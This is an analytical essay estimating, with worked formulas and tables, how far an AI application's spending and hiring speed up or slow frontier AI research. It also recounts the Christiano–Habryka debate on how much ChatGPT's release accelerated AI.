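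| Elasticity, η | Added research per dollar, market of $108 billion | Added research per dollar, market of $400 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.23 (Dubois and co-authors) | $0.21 | $0.06 |
| 1 (research grows in proportion) | $0.93 | $0.25 |
| 4 (low end of Acemoglu and Linn) | $3.70 | $1.00 |

These amounts estimate p + a, not a alone. A larger market leads to more research partly because labs spend their extra revenue and partly because investors expect higher sales and supply more capital. The valuation method also measures the investors' response, so its result shouldn't be added to a figure from the table, though each can be used to check the other. The working values, p = 0.4 and a = 0.3, add up to 0.7. That total corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.76 in today's market and lies between the two drug estimates. Adding the table's $0.93 to it would count much of the same research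 twice and raise the calorie counter's gain from 38 seconds to 89.

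## From extra spending to days of progress

The 38-second estimate for the calorie counter depends on three placeholder values: total research spending of $100 billion (S), annual doubling of that spending (G = 2) and full effectiveness for each added dollar (e = 1). Data from 2026 allow better values for all three.

The conversion into time compares the added spending with the trend. Suppose research spending without the application is S₀Gᵗ after t years. If the application raises spending by a fraction x throughout, spending at time t equals what the trend would have reached Δ years later:

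(1 + x) S₀Gᵗ = S₀Gᵗ⁺ᐞ, so Gᐞ = 1 + x, and Δ = ln(1 + x) / ln G

The raised triangle stands for Δ. With x = 1% and G = 2.5, Δ is 0.00995/0.916, or 0.0109 years, which is 4.0 days. With G = 4, Δ is 2.6 days. Faster growth makes the gain smaller because the trend would have reached the same level sooner anyway.

### Total research spending in 2026

No one publishes a total for frontier research spending, but two labs' accounts provide a starting point for an estimate. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development expense rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. The same growth rate would bring it to $47 billion in 2026.

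Two rough checks support a figure near that. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Sacra projects $14.1 billion for inference, which leaves about $36 billion for research computing, before salaries. For the second check, The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports a $9.3 billion operating loss on that revenue, so costs for the quarter were $15 billion. At the reported gross margin of 39%, serving customers cost $3.5 billion. The other $11.5 billion, or $46 billion a year, paid for research, sales and administration.

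Anthropic's research budget was $9.7 billion in the first half of the year. Its computing costs then rose steeply, so $30 billion for the whole year is a fair guess.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX don't publish separate accounts for frontier research, but Epoch AI has estimated their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, and the other three together had perhaps 3.5 million. If those three spent as much per chip on research as OpenAI and Anthropic, they would add about $90 billion. They own many of their chips instead of renting them, and Google uses some of its chips to serve its own products, so $75 billion seems more likely.

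That makes S about $150 billion, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $200 billion. It leaves out Chinese labs and smaller developers.

### Choosing the growth rate

G has to describe the growth of the same quantity that x is a fraction of. Published growth rates for AI measure quite different things:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Time gained by a permanent 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of all new AI chips | 2.5× | 4.0 days |
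| OpenAI's spending on computing | 3× | 3.3 days |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4× | 2.6 days |
| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 2.4 days |
| Computing used to train a frontier language model | 5× | 2.3 days |

The top row comes from Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), which tracked the chips sold each quarter. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. It may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The spending rates come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the rate for agents comes from its *Our latest work*. Epoch AI puts the growth in training between 4× and 6×.

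A mismatch between G and S can produce a large error. An addition of $1.5 billion is 1% of frontier labs' research spending, but only about 0.15% of the nearly $1 trillion a year that the world is investing in AI chips and data centres. The addition gains 2.6 days when measured against frontier research, with G = 4, and 0.6 days when measured against world investment, with G = 2.5. Each calculation is consistent, but they measure progress towards different things. Combining the 1% from the first with the G = 2.5 from the second gives 4.0 days, which is not a valid estimate of either kind of progress.

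Computing power also grows faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computing each year. OpenAI's computing power has roughly quadrupled each year while its spending on computing tripled. Spending an extra 1% brings a given level of spending forward by 3.3 days but a given level of computing power by only 2.6, since money spent earlier buys slightly less. Capability depends on computing power, so the growth of computing power is the better guide.

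Frontier labs can't keep quadrupling their computing while the world's supply grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI chips at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple each year while the world stock triples, they will use about 80% within five years. Their growth then has to slow to the world's rate unless chip production speeds up greatly. A G of 3 is a reasonable working value for the next few years. Research staff, who are part of S, are also growing more slowly than computing. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a forum post, puts yearly headcount growth at 2× for OpenAI, 2.4× for Anthropic and 1.4× for DeepMind.

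### Permanent, temporary and early money

The formula applies once an increase in spending has lasted long enough to take full effect. To estimate the effect before then, suppose that capability depends on all research spending to date and that annual spending grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. The latest year then accounts for 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of the total. Raising that year's spending by 1% adds 0.6% to the total, which brings progress forward by 2.4 days.

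What happens next depends on where the money came from. If the 1% continues every year, the gain climbs towards 4.0 days. If it stops, the addition becomes a smaller and smaller part of a growing total. And if the lab spent the money in the first year instead of the second, the total is back on trend by the end of the second year:

| Time since the increase began | 1% more every year | 1% more in the first year only | Same dollars moved from year 2 to year 1 |
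| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2.4 days | 2.4 days | 2.4 days |
| 2 years | 3.3 days | 1.0 day | 0 |
| 3 years | 3.7 days | 0.4 days | 0 |

An investor who funds a lab six months earlier than planned mostly changes when the lab gets the money, not how much it gets. This can bring a near milestone forward, but later ones arrive when they would have anyway. An application whose bill stays constant falls between the first two columns, because its payments continue but become a smaller share of total spending.

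### When money meets a shortage of chips

Scarce chips and power lower e, because some of the added money only raises their prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough computing to meet demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in chip production in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor.

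Even with a fixed supply, frontier labs can get more chips by outbidding other buyers. Let f be the labs' share of all spending on AI computing. If they spend 1% more and everyone else spends the same amount, total spending and the price of computing both rise by f%. The labs end up with about (1 − f)% more computing. With f at 0.4, they get 0.6% more, so e is 0.6. If f grows to 0.8, e falls to 0.2.

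Supply does respond over time. If the supply elasticity of chips is s, then

e ≈ 1 − f / (1 + s),

which is 0.8 when f is 0.4 and s is 1. This applies to a small customer's money as well as a large one's, since each added dollar has the same proportional effect on price.

Long contracts also delay the effect. SemiAnalysis reports that labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, and that by spring 2026 buyers had booked all the capacity due before August or September. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a five-year lease of Google chips for Anthropic that lenders are funding in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. Money that arrives today may not change how many chips a lab has until next year. If total research spending triples in that year, the same sum will gain only about a third as much time as it would now.

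Orders placed in advance can still grow quickly. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI raised its planned computing bill by $256 billion between February and July. The same Epoch AI analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing, because investors lent nearly $50 billion for an Anthropic programme announced when the company had less than $9 billion of annualized revenue.

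Diminishing returns don't necessarily reduce e. Each tenfold increase in computing may bring a smaller improvement than the last, but this applies to both the trend and the addition, so an extra 1% still moves the lab to where the trend would have been 2.6 or 4.0 days later. Crowding does reduce the early gain, because several teams working at once may try the same idea. If progress rises only with the square root of effort, the 2.4 days gained after one year at G = 2.5 become about 1.5. The gain from a permanent increase still approaches 4.0 days, but more slowly.

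### What a slowdown in computing would do

Economists have studied the opposite case, in which computing grows more slowly than expected. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This measure, an AI's *time horizon*, is how long a person needs to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4's time horizon was about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's statistical method and fits other statistical models to the same data.

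In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the lab's algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months while research compute also grew at a steady rate. Given these trends, the model implies that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too.

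To test this, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The algorithms are nearly the same within a family, so the theory predicts a straight line when time horizon is plotted against computing, both on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and test, and 95% after the researchers adjusted for how efficiently each model had been trained. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider two families decisive.

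They then used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, and projected that AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. If the flattening is real, the delays are longer, and one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans, so the slowdown may come later than in these forecasts.

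These delays run to years because the growth rate changes. Computing reaches 64 times its present level in three years if it grows fourfold a year, compared with four and a half years if it grows 2.5-fold. The gap is larger for more distant milestones. A single application slightly raises the level of spending but doesn't change the growth rate, so there is a limit to how much time it can save.

The study also helps to estimate e for money that buys only computing. Its main model treats computing as the only input to research, which makes e equal to 1. An appendix adds researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. With researchers included, halving the growth of computing cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Computing then accounts for about 90% of progress, so a lab that buys 1% more computing without hiring anyone gets about 90% of the gain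 it would get if e were 1.

### Swapping researchers for computing power

The 90% figure is based on the assumption that researchers and computing can replace each other to a moderate degree. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which a firm increases its computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, so careful thought can replace many experiments and vice versa. If σ is near zero, they are strong complements, and more of one achieves almost nothing without more of the other.

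Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gives 2.58, which means labs can easily substitute between researchers and compute. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so it measures compute by how many near-frontier experiments a lab can run. It gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means almost no substitution.

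The data are too limited to distinguish between the models. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. For lack of better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that research computing was always a third of training computing. The number of near-frontier experiments is the ratio of the two, so the assumption keeps that number constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

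If σ is high, a lab short of experienced researchers can spend extra money on chips instead and lose little. If σ is near zero, e depends on which input is scarce. More chips help a lot when researchers are waiting for them, but very little when the lab lacks ideas for using the chips it already has. The rising rents suggest that chips have been the scarcer input in 2026, which favours a fairly high e for money spent on chips.

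### When AI does the research

Automation could push e above one if early gains lead to further gains. How far depends on whether the inputs to research grow on a fixed schedule or depend on how good the models are. If the number of chips a lab will have in March 2028 is fixed regardless of its models, a permanent 1% addition gains at most 4.0 days at G = 2.5. The same limit holds even if AI takes over the research and progress becomes explosive. AI researchers in Whitfill and Wu's equations still run on chips, so if the chip supply grows on a fixed schedule, 1% more chips brings the explosion forward by at most 4.0 days.

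The result changes if better models bring in the money that buys the chips. Reaching a milestone a day early then moves the next round of spending a day earlier too. In the extreme case, where every input depends on the models a lab already has, 1% more input can make the whole process run 1% faster. A milestone that would have taken three years then comes 11 days early, so e is about 2.7, and one that would have taken six years comes 22 days early. The time gained from a one-year boost also persists instead of fading.

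There is some evidence for this kind of feedback. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a surge in demand for coding agents, and that Anthropic signed several large computing contracts in April. AI is also doing more of the research. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (October 2026), but this measures how much AI the researchers use, and their output may have grown much less. In an earlier and more direct example, cited by Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut training time for language models by 1%.

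But each link in the loop can weaken. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labour for tasks AI can't yet do, and of computing for experiments, running AI researchers and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the shortage of human labour. In its model, research requires many different tasks, so the ones only people can do limit overall progress, although their share shrinks as AI improves. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, which may be the harder limit. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six AI models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

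Whitfill and Wu also work out when software progress could become explosive without new chips. If researchers and computing are substitutes, improvements must make later ones easier to find, or at least not much harder. If they are complements, the requirement is so strict that, if it were met, a fixed number of human researchers could already cause explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. The effect on e doesn't require explosive progress, but it does require the chip supply to respond to better models. That response will be incomplete over the next two or three years because factories and power stations take years to build.

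A reasonable working value for e seems to be 0.6. This is based on a chip supply that responds somewhat to price and the 90% figure for money that buys only computing, with a small reduction for long contracts. The value could range from 0.2, if labs come to dominate a fixed supply of chips, to 2, if better models bring in more chips quickly. With S at $150 billion and G at 3, the calorie counter's 38 seconds fall to 16 if e is 1 and to about 10 if e is 0.6.

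## Whether application companies take talent from frontier labs or supply it

The calorie counter's payments to labs speed up frontier AI by about 10 seconds. Its effect on where a handful of engineers work could speed it up or slow it down by just as much. An engineer who builds the app isn't training models at a lab, which slows frontier progress. But the engineer may learn skills that labs want, and a lab may later hire the whole team.

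### What a lab loses when an engineer works elsewhere

A company that employs people who might otherwise have worked at a lab delays the frontier by roughly

delay = staff × chance of a lab job otherwise × share of the post the lab could not refill × effect per researcher.

The last term is the hardest to estimate because nobody seems to have measured how much one researcher speeds up AI, so this estimate uses pay as a guide. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that Anthropic's compensation costs average $106,920 per employee a month, or $1.28 million a year. If Anthropic judges its staff well, the average employee is worth at least that much to it. With G at 3, adding $1.28 million to the $150 billion a year that labs spend on research gains about 4 minutes. The earlier reduction for scarce chips doesn't apply because the lab gains a person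 rather than money to spend on chips.

The 4 minutes could be too low, because the average pay includes sales staff and lawyers, and researchers presumably earn more. It could also be too high, because a lab that misses a hire keeps the money it would have paid. That saving is smaller than the full pay, because $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion was stock, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews. That leaves about $450,000 a year in cash per employee.

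Pay is a worse guide to the value of the most famous researchers' work, because it partly reflects how hard labs bid against one another. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. By the same calculation, someone whose work was worth $100 million a year to AI research would speed up frontier AI by about 5 hours.

Evidence on how well labs can refill a post is mixed. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), and DoNews reports that this was five times as many as at the end of 2024. A company growing that fast can evidently find people. But Anthropic also told investors that the density of talent matters more than the amount, which suggests it would rather leave a post empty than lower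 its standard. One half is a fair guess for a good engineer, and it is also the midpoint of Todd's range for ordinary careers.

Now take a company of 20 good engineers, and suppose that one in ten would otherwise have worked at a lab. The labs lose 20 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one post, and the delay is 4 minutes. The result depends mostly on who the 20 people are:

| Team of 20 | Chance of a lab job | Share not refilled | Effect per person | Delay |
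| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary app developers | 2% | 0.3 | 4 minutes | about 30 seconds |
| Engineers whom labs try to hire | 10% | 0.5 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Former lab researchers | 60% | 0.7 | 40 minutes | about 5½ hours |

All the fractions are guesses, as is the assumption that a former lab researcher is worth ten average employees. But the value in the bottom row is about 700 times the value in the top row, and no plausible change to the guesses would close that gap.

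### The founder who gets pushed aside

A new company can also send people to labs by taking an idea that someone else wanted. In the LessWrong writer's example, the calorie counter pushes a rival into fitness coaching, and two displacements later someone takes a job at OpenAI.

Taken literally, the chain is unlikely, because three founders in a row have to give way and the third then has to join a lab. If each gives way half the time and the third then joins a lab one time in ten, the chance is 0.5³ × 0.1, or about 1%.

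The writer replied that such a chain takes years, and that the rival would more likely compete anyway and fail after six months. But they also thought that people who need a second choice of work pick AI capabilities more often than alignment.

The reply rules out the long chain, but it also describes a much shorter one, in which a rival founder fails after six months and then looks for a job, possibly at a lab. Anthropic's pay would make a lab attractive to someone whose start-up had failed, but labs reject most applicants, so the pay is better evidence of who applies than of who gets hired.

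The length of the chain has little effect on the total. When a founder starts a company, the founder stops looking for other work and, with probability b, a rival gives up and starts looking. If the two have similar prospects, the rival is as likely to join a lab as the founder would have been, and just as likely to start another company and displace someone else. The chain therefore offsets a fraction b of the expected loss to labs. If b is 0.5, a founder with a 10% chance of a lab job reduces the expected number of people at labs by 0.05 instead of 0.1.

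The effect is different for a founder who would never work at a lab, perhaps out of fear of what labs are building. Starting a company then diverts nobody from a lab, but may still push a rival towards one. If b is 0.5, the rival has a 10% chance of joining a lab, and joining fills half a post that the lab couldn't otherwise fill, the founder speeds up the frontier by about 6 seconds. That is small, but the founders who worry most about acceleration might expect this part of the talent effect to slow the frontier rather than speed it up.

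### Teams that labs have bought

Good public data on moves between start-ups and labs is scarce, so the case that application companies supply talent relies mostly on individual deals.

In 2024 Google hired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's models (Cai 2024, *Google hires top talent from startup Character.AI, signs licensing deal*). According to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, all from the research team, moved with them. The deal cost Google about $2.7 billion (Huxiu 2026, *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人*), or about $84 million for each person who moved, counting the founders.

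Both founders had worked at Google before starting Character.AI, so the deal supplied the lab with less new talent than it appears to. Huxiu reports that Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind nearly all current language models, left in 2021 because Google wouldn't release a chatbot called Meena. Google therefore lost him for about three years and then paid to get him back. The other 30 may be new talent, if they would not have joined a lab otherwise. Character.AI was also training its own models until the deal, so its researchers had already been doing some of the same work as researchers at a lab.

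The coding company Windsurf is closer to an ordinary application company. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for it. After that offer lapsed in July 2025, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license some of Windsurf's technology and hire part of its team, without taking a stake, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Sacra's *Codeium split between Google and Cognition* reports that Google hired the two founders and roughly 40 others. Most of the company's 250 employees stayed, according to Board Stewardship's *Windsurf Co-Founders Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen & Team To Join Google DeepMind*. Built In's *Windsurf Joins Cognition After Google Hires CEO in $2.4B Deal* reports that another start-up, Cognition, bought what remained within days.

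Google paid about $57 million for each person who came from Windsurf, but this figure doesn't measure one engineer's value to AI progress. The sum included the licence and a payout to investors. Part of it also went toward keeping the team away from OpenAI, which benefited Google but not the labs as a group.

In December 2025, Anthropic bought Bun, which makes software that runs JavaScript programs and that Claude Code depends on. Bun said it had no revenue but had raised $26 million and could have kept operating for more than four years. Its team, which had grown to 14 after its last funding round, still works on Bun, now inside Anthropic. The purchase may have changed less than it seems, since Bun had already been prioritizing Claude Code's problems for several months.

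The purchases of 2026 also lean towards tools and customers. OpenAI's included Ona, which provides cloud environments for AI agents (Clubic, *La guerre des agents*, 2026), and Northslope, which helps businesses use AI. Northslope was the second purchase in two months by OpenAI's deployment arm (Dina, *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models*, 2026). In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose agents help drug companies manage development (Mills, *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio*, 2026). It then bought Pierre Computer, which makes developer tools (Deutscher, *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*, 2026).

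The largest deal by far was SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor. The Decoder notes that the deal brought talent to SpaceX's AI business, xAI, which had lost dozens of engineers and data-training staff. Fortune (2026) says the goal was a coding agent that could compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Frontier labs seem to get most of their best-known recruits from outside application companies. *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists people from rival labs, large technology companies and a data-centre firm. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) does include the creator of OpenClaw, a popular personal AI agent. But both lists come from a trade magazine and cover famous people, so they would leave out an engineer who moves from a small start-up to a lab.

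An application can also supply labs indirectly, by drawing people into AI. Suppose one company's success persuades 100 students to learn AI engineering, two of them join labs, and the labs could have filled one of those two posts anyway. The labs gain one filled post, which equals their loss from the 20 good engineers. A calorie counter with 10,000 users is unlikely to persuade 100 students, and there seems to be no good count of how many newcomers even a famous product attracts.

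### Research talent and product engineering

In its deals with Character.AI and Windsurf, Google hired mainly researchers and senior developers. The Decoder's *Google acquires key AI talent and tech from Character.AI* reports that most of Character.AI's staff stayed to work on the product. Windsurf's sales and product staff mostly stayed too.

Labs pay so much for a few researchers because their knowledge is hard to get from papers or code. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most coveted researchers know which ideas to pursue, have run enormous experiments and can recruit other scientists. One departure can lead to others. But the moves Axios describes were mainly between labs. Shazeer left Google again in June 2026, this time for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper went from Google to Anthropic. To a first approximation, these moves don't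 change how fast the frontier advances, just as switching API spending from one lab to another doesn't.

Application companies mostly teach product engineering, which means making a model useful to customers at low cost and without embarrassing failures. Few people learn to run very large experiments there. Labs also want product engineers, who affect the frontier by bringing in revenue. Anthropic earned $6.6 million per employee over the twelve months to September. Suppose that a product engineer adds that much, and that frontier labs would have received 60% of it anyway. Using the earlier values for the labs' own spending and their investors' response (p + a = 0.7) and for the effectiveness of extra money (e = 0.6), the engineer speeds up frontier AI by about 3½ minutes, close to the 4 minutes estimated from pay. This is probably too high, because most of the revenue depends on the models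 and chips, so one more engineer adds less than the average revenue per employee.

Product engineers can also speed up research more directly, because labs' own researchers use coding agents. A team that improves Claude Code, for example, may improve the research as well. Anthropic credits its collaboration with Bun for the Claude Code team's speed. A team that improves an app's screen for photographing meals has no comparable effect.

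### As AI does more of the work

Automation changes two terms in the formula for delay. One is the share of a post that a lab can't refill, which should fall for ordinary engineers because AI can do more of their work. Even before Anthropic bought Bun, a Claude Code bot had the most accepted code changes of any account on the project. If a bot can do most of an engineer's work, a lab loses little when that engineer builds apps instead.

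Each person who directs research may come to have a larger effect on the speed of AI. Someone who once led five colleagues may now set the direction for hundreds of agents, so a bad choice of experiments wastes more. Axios similarly says that companies are placing extraordinary value on a tiny number of people while racing to automate the rest of the research. Those people should stay this valuable as long as they are better than AI at choosing what to work on. Once they aren't, the value of human researchers falls, and where they work no longer matters much to the speed of AI.

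Anthropic seems to expect this soon. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. Yet it has kept hiring quickly, which is hard to square with the idea that it already has little use for more people. (Some of them may be there to sell the models.)

Over a short timetable, the talent a start-up diverts from labs also matters more than the talent it supplies to them. Suppose an engineer spends two years at a start-up and then joins a lab, where the experience makes them 1.5 times as useful as they would have been. If each year of work counts equally, the lab needs four years to make up for the two it lost. The engineer's time at the start-up therefore delays any milestone reached within six years of their joining it, and speeds up only later ones. For a founder who mainly cares about the next few years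 of AI, training people whom labs will hire in 2029 is a minor concern.

### Which companies slow the labs

A small consumer app probably slows the labs very slightly by taking talent from them. The calorie counter takes in $1.2 million a year before the app store's commission, so it could hardly employ 20 engineers. If it employs four ordinary developers, the table's top row gives a delay of about 6 seconds, or 3 if displacing a rival cancels half of it. Either delay is less than the 10 seconds gained from the app's payments. But if just one founder would otherwise have had a 50% chance of a job at a lab, that adds a delay of about a minute, and the app slows AI overall.

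When researchers leave a frontier lab to start a company that builds applications, the frontier slows much more, for as long as they stay away. Character.AI is only a partial example, because its researchers kept training models. If a lab buys such a company, the delay mostly ends. The purchase should count as new talent for the labs only if the researchers would have stayed away from labs without the start-up.

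Companies that make coding tools and the software that AI agents run on are the most likely to supply talent to labs, because labs keep buying them, but even their gains and losses for labs are close. If one in ten of Windsurf's 250 employees would otherwise have worked at a lab, and labs could fill half of the resulting vacancies with other people, Windsurf left labs about 12 posts short before its deal with Google. After the deal, Google had 42 of those employees. On the same assumptions, they filled 19 posts that labs would not otherwise have filled, while the 208 who stayed in applications still left labs about 10 posts short, for a net gain of about 9. But Google chose the people it wanted most, who were also the most likely to have worked at a lab without Windsurf. If half of the 42 would have done so, the gain disappears.

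Cursor is a stronger example of an application company supplying talent to a lab, because SpaceX bought the whole company and took on most of its staff. Most application companies never receive such an offer, but a founder can't rule one out in advance. A founder who doesn't want to strengthen a lab's staff can make an offer less likely by choosing a product that labs have little reason to buy, and a calorie counter seems fairly safe.

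## How much ChatGPT's release sped up AI

The calorie counter's effects amount to seconds. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is at the other extreme. In early 2023, two people argued publicly about how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because of its release. Their figures describe a much smaller industry than today's, but both showed their working, so readers can see exactly where they disagreed.

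The argument began over *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano, who had led work on RLHF at OpenAI, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that ChatGPT had sped up AI a great deal.

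### Habryka's $10 billion

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had the same effect as about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities research. He argued that it had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He also denied that someone else was bound to release a similar product soon. He said that a year and a half had passed since GPT-3 (it was actually more than two years), and that the only other capabilities lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

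Christiano asked how much total AI investment there would be in 2023, and how much it could plausibly vary. Habryka's answer works out as follows:

| Step | Low | High |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total AI investment in 2023 | $200 billion | $500 billion |
| Variation between years (50% of the total) | $100 billion | $250 billion |
| Part that depends on which products take off (half of the variation) | $50 billion | $125 billion |
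| ChatGPT's $10 billion as a share of that part | 20% | 8% |

Habryka thought 8% to 20% was believable for the most successful AI product yet, and said even 40% wouldn't seem crazy. When the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

Another reader thought the totals were inflated, because a large technology company that put $50 billion into AI in one year, and spent $2 on equipment for every $1 of salary, would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The reader guessed $50 billion for all the big companies together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and new organisations gives $150 billion, and $10 billion is nearly 7% of that. A lower total makes ChatGPT's share larger, unless the $10 billion is inflated too.

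### Christiano's objections

Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models. The models had improved a lot since GPT-3, but most of their users were developers using an API. ChatGPT put one in a chat window that anyone could open. GeekWire, reporting on court filings, notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology. Christiano thought the public would soon have recognized the models' abilities anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. So he preferred to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

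GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Suppose ChatGPT started $10 billion a year of extra investment that GPT-4 would otherwise have started. ChatGPT then added 15 weeks' worth of that investment, or $2.9 billion in total, rather than $10 billion every year. If the same boom would have begun 15 weeks later, ChatGPT can't have brought any later milestone forward by more than 15 weeks. The true figure must be lower, because chip factories and much of the research were on separate schedules. The 15-week limit doesn't hold if GPT-4 would have caused a weaker boom.

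Some of the speedup may also reverse later. Christiano argues that the longer people underestimate AI, the more abruptly they invest once they realize their mistake. But he didn't think speeding up AI was harmless. When a reader argued that RLHF must have been neutral if others would have developed it anyway, he replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot" and that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner.

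Habryka and Christiano also disagreed about how much of the credit belonged to RLHF. Habryka gave it at least half, while Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have worked about as well. Habryka pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have had no RLHF and behaved so erratically that he called it economically unviable. Another reader replied that Microsoft had just trained it badly. Christiano guessed that his own years of work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

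### Why variances add up and effects don't

Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of assigning credit would give out far too much credit in total. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, Microsoft's willingness to invest, GPT-3 and the design behind modern language models had all mattered too, and he wrote that such causes must together add up to 100% of the variance in AI investment, "not 100000%".

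He later corrected this in Habryka's favour. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the *standard deviation*, measures a typical swing. Suppose 100 independent causes each push AI investment up or down by $10 billion. Measured in billions of dollars, each cause contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. The variances of independent causes add up, so the total is 10,000 and the standard deviation is $100 billion. The effects themselves add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the typical swing, but investment would move that far only if all 100 causes pushed the same way, and usually most of them cancel.

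The correction also changes Habryka's table. In the low case, the standard deviation is $100 billion, so the variance is 10,000, and the half that depends on products is 5,000. ChatGPT's $10 billion, squared, accounts for 100 of that, or 2%, rather than the 20% Habryka thought he had to defend. In the high case, it accounts for 0.3% rather than 8%. An effect of $10 billion is therefore much less remarkable than either of them first assumed. This doesn't show that ChatGPT had such an effect, and the calculation treats the causes as independent, although ChatGPT wouldn't have existed without OpenAI.

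### From one week to sixteen

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was counting investment, he was probably happy to accept the $10 billion, as a rise of 2% to 5%. Their estimates of the time gained still differed widely:

| Change | Christiano | Habryka |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total investment 2% to 5% higher | 1 to 2 weeks | |
| The same rise for a single year | less than 1 week | |
| Releasing ChatGPT, all effects included | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |

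Converting money into time explains little of the gap. If spending triples every year, the formula turns a lasting rise of 2% to 5% into 7 to 16 days, very close to Christiano's figure.

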